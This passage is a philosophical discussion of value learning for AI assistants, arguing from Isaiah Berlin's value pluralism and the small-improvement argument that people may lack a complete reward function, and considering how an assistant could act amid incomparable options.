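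Christiano suspects that cognitive science may never reveal what people really want, and may instead show that the question isn't well defined. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) defends a similar view on philosophical grounds, drawing on Isaiah Berlin's argument that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. But a reward function ranks every pair of outcomes. If Berlin is right, some pairs have no ranking, and there are no correct weights for an assistant to find. It would then be a mistake to ask whether a person's reward function is identifiable, because the person wouldn't have one.

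Such a person can look irrational. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* points out that people who compare chatbot answers usually have to pick one, even if they find the two incomparable. Someone who does may choose at random and reverse her choice when she sees the same pair again. The paper proves that an assistant that assumes she has a complete ranking will mistake this behavior for limited rationality.

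Philosophers test for such cases with the small-improvement argument. Suppose the principal has to choose between a job near her parents and a more interesting one abroad, and would pick each half the time. The employer near her parents then adds a small bonus. She would always take that job with the bonus over the same job without it, but she is still evenly torn between it and the job abroad. Under a Boltzmann model with a constant β, the first even split means that the two jobs are worth the same, and the second means that the bonus is worth nothing. That contradicts her preference for the bonus, so the model is wrong. But her choices can't show whether the jobs are incomparable to her or whether she has a definite preference and is too overwhelmed to act on it. Deciding between these explanations requires a normative assumption, as does deciding which of her breakfasts are mistakes.

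The best objection to Spizzirri's view is that an assistant has to act anyway, which he accepts. A system can keep several rankings of outcomes, one for each value, and discard any option that is worse on all of them. To choose among the rest, it must weigh the values against each other, choose arbitrarily or ask a person. If it weighs them, it is using a reward function, whether or not there is a true one. Asking suits the choice between two jobs, which the principal would want to make herself, but Spizzirri notes that it doesn't scale to every decision. An assistant that runs a household trades her money against her time, and her comfort against her health, many times a day, and she employs it partly to avoid making those decisions herself.
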